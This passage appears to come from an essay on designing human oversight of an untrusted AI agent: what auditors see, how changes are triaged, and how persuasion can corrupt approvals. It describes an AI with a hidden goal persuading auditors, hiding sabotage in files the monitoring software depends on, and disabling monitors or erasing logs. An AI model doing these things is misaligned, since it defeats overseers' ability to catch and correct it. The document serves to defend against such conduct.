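| What reaches the auditor | The agent's note without pressure or compliments, and rerun tests | Data and code first, then the explanation, then questions | A form with fixed entries, and no conversation |
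| Who decides | One auditor, drawn at random after submission | A specialist, and a second auditor who never sees the explanation | Two auditors drawn at random, who must both approve |

**Routine changes** don't justify any restriction that greatly reduces usefulness, because a model would have to steer in about a fifth of them for even the adviser to be worthwhile. Tang and colleagues found that 90.50% of the episodes they studied made extra work for developers and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage to a system. That supports treating most coding work as routine, though the AI judge that rated the damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. Deleting deadlines and compliments still makes sense, since it barely makes an honest agent less useful. The main danger is that nobody will notice a bad change and reverse it, so the developer should give a small random sample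 of routine changes the strict treatment.

**Research results** are the hardest case, because the auditor needs the explanation most and can check it least. An adviser may help no more than it did in the hiring scenario, where it helped by 19 points, which gives the 4.3% in the table. The true figure is probably higher, because Wachowiak and colleagues found that false alarms were especially harmful in that scenario. The developer would do better to pay to have the analysis repeated from the raw data. It should still let auditors ask questions, because banning them would leave auditors unable to understand much of the work.

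Strict limits are most valuable, and lose the least usefulness, when auditors decide whether to grant an agent's request for a permission. An agent waiting for a permission can usually carry on with the ones it has, so a mistaken refusal does little harm. Auditors also need few arguments to decide, since they can check the request against a written policy. If the policy doesn't cover the request, they should refuse it until someone changes the policy.

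Suppose auditors spend two hours on each of six permission requests a day and an hour and a half on each of twenty research results. Those 26 decisions take 42 of the team's 96 hours. The other 54 hours are enough to review 324 routine changes at ten minutes each, and the developer would have to merge any others without human review. That is uncomfortable, but if auditors reviewed everything equally, a request for new permissions would get the same ten minutes as a routine change such as a new button.

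The agent must not classify its own requests. An ordinary program can sort changes by the files they touch and put any change it can't classify in the strict group. An untrusted model that has learned the sorting rules may still hide sabotage in a file that looks routine but that the logging program depends on. The list of sensitive files must therefore include every file the monitoring software uses, and the random sample gives the developer some chance of finding what the list missed.

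### Blind oversight or worthless oversight

The best argument against tight limits is that overseers catch misbehaving agents by looking at what the agents did and said. METR found that none of the agents in its 44 incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. An auditor who sees only a form with seven entries can't notice that an explanation contradicts the code, or that an agent has become evasive. Over time she will also understand less of the system and be less able to tell whether the form includes the right questions.

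The opposite objection is that loose limits make oversight worthless, because people who talk freely with a persuasive model end up approving what it wants. Even with the adviser, the AI with a hidden goal got the outcome it wanted in 30.4% of decisions. If auditors with an adviser approved 80% of honest changes, an approval would multiply the odds that a change was honest by only about 2.6 (80/30.4).

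Warnings may also give people false confidence. Smith and colleagues' labels for manipulative phrases worked well, but the researchers worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts people to manipulation while implying that it is safe to keep talking. They suggest that when manipulation is severe or persistent, the safest course may be to switch to another AI, consult a source that isn't an AI, or stop using the system.

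A company can answer much of the first objection by showing very little to the auditors who vote on a request and having an investigator with no vote read the complete logs. METR's finding is a strong reason to keep those logs and have somebody read them, but the reader doesn't have to be the person whose approval the agent wants. If the company has twelve auditors, making one of them a full-time investigator takes away about 8% of its reviewing time.

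The objection remains strong for research results. An auditor can refuse a permission without understanding the agent's reasons, but she can't responsibly accept a claim about a new training method without understanding the reasons for it. For research, the developer has to accept more exposure to the agent's arguments and spend more on repeating its experiments. For permissions, the second objection is more convincing, because an approval that the agent can get through persuasion gives little protection where the company needs it most.
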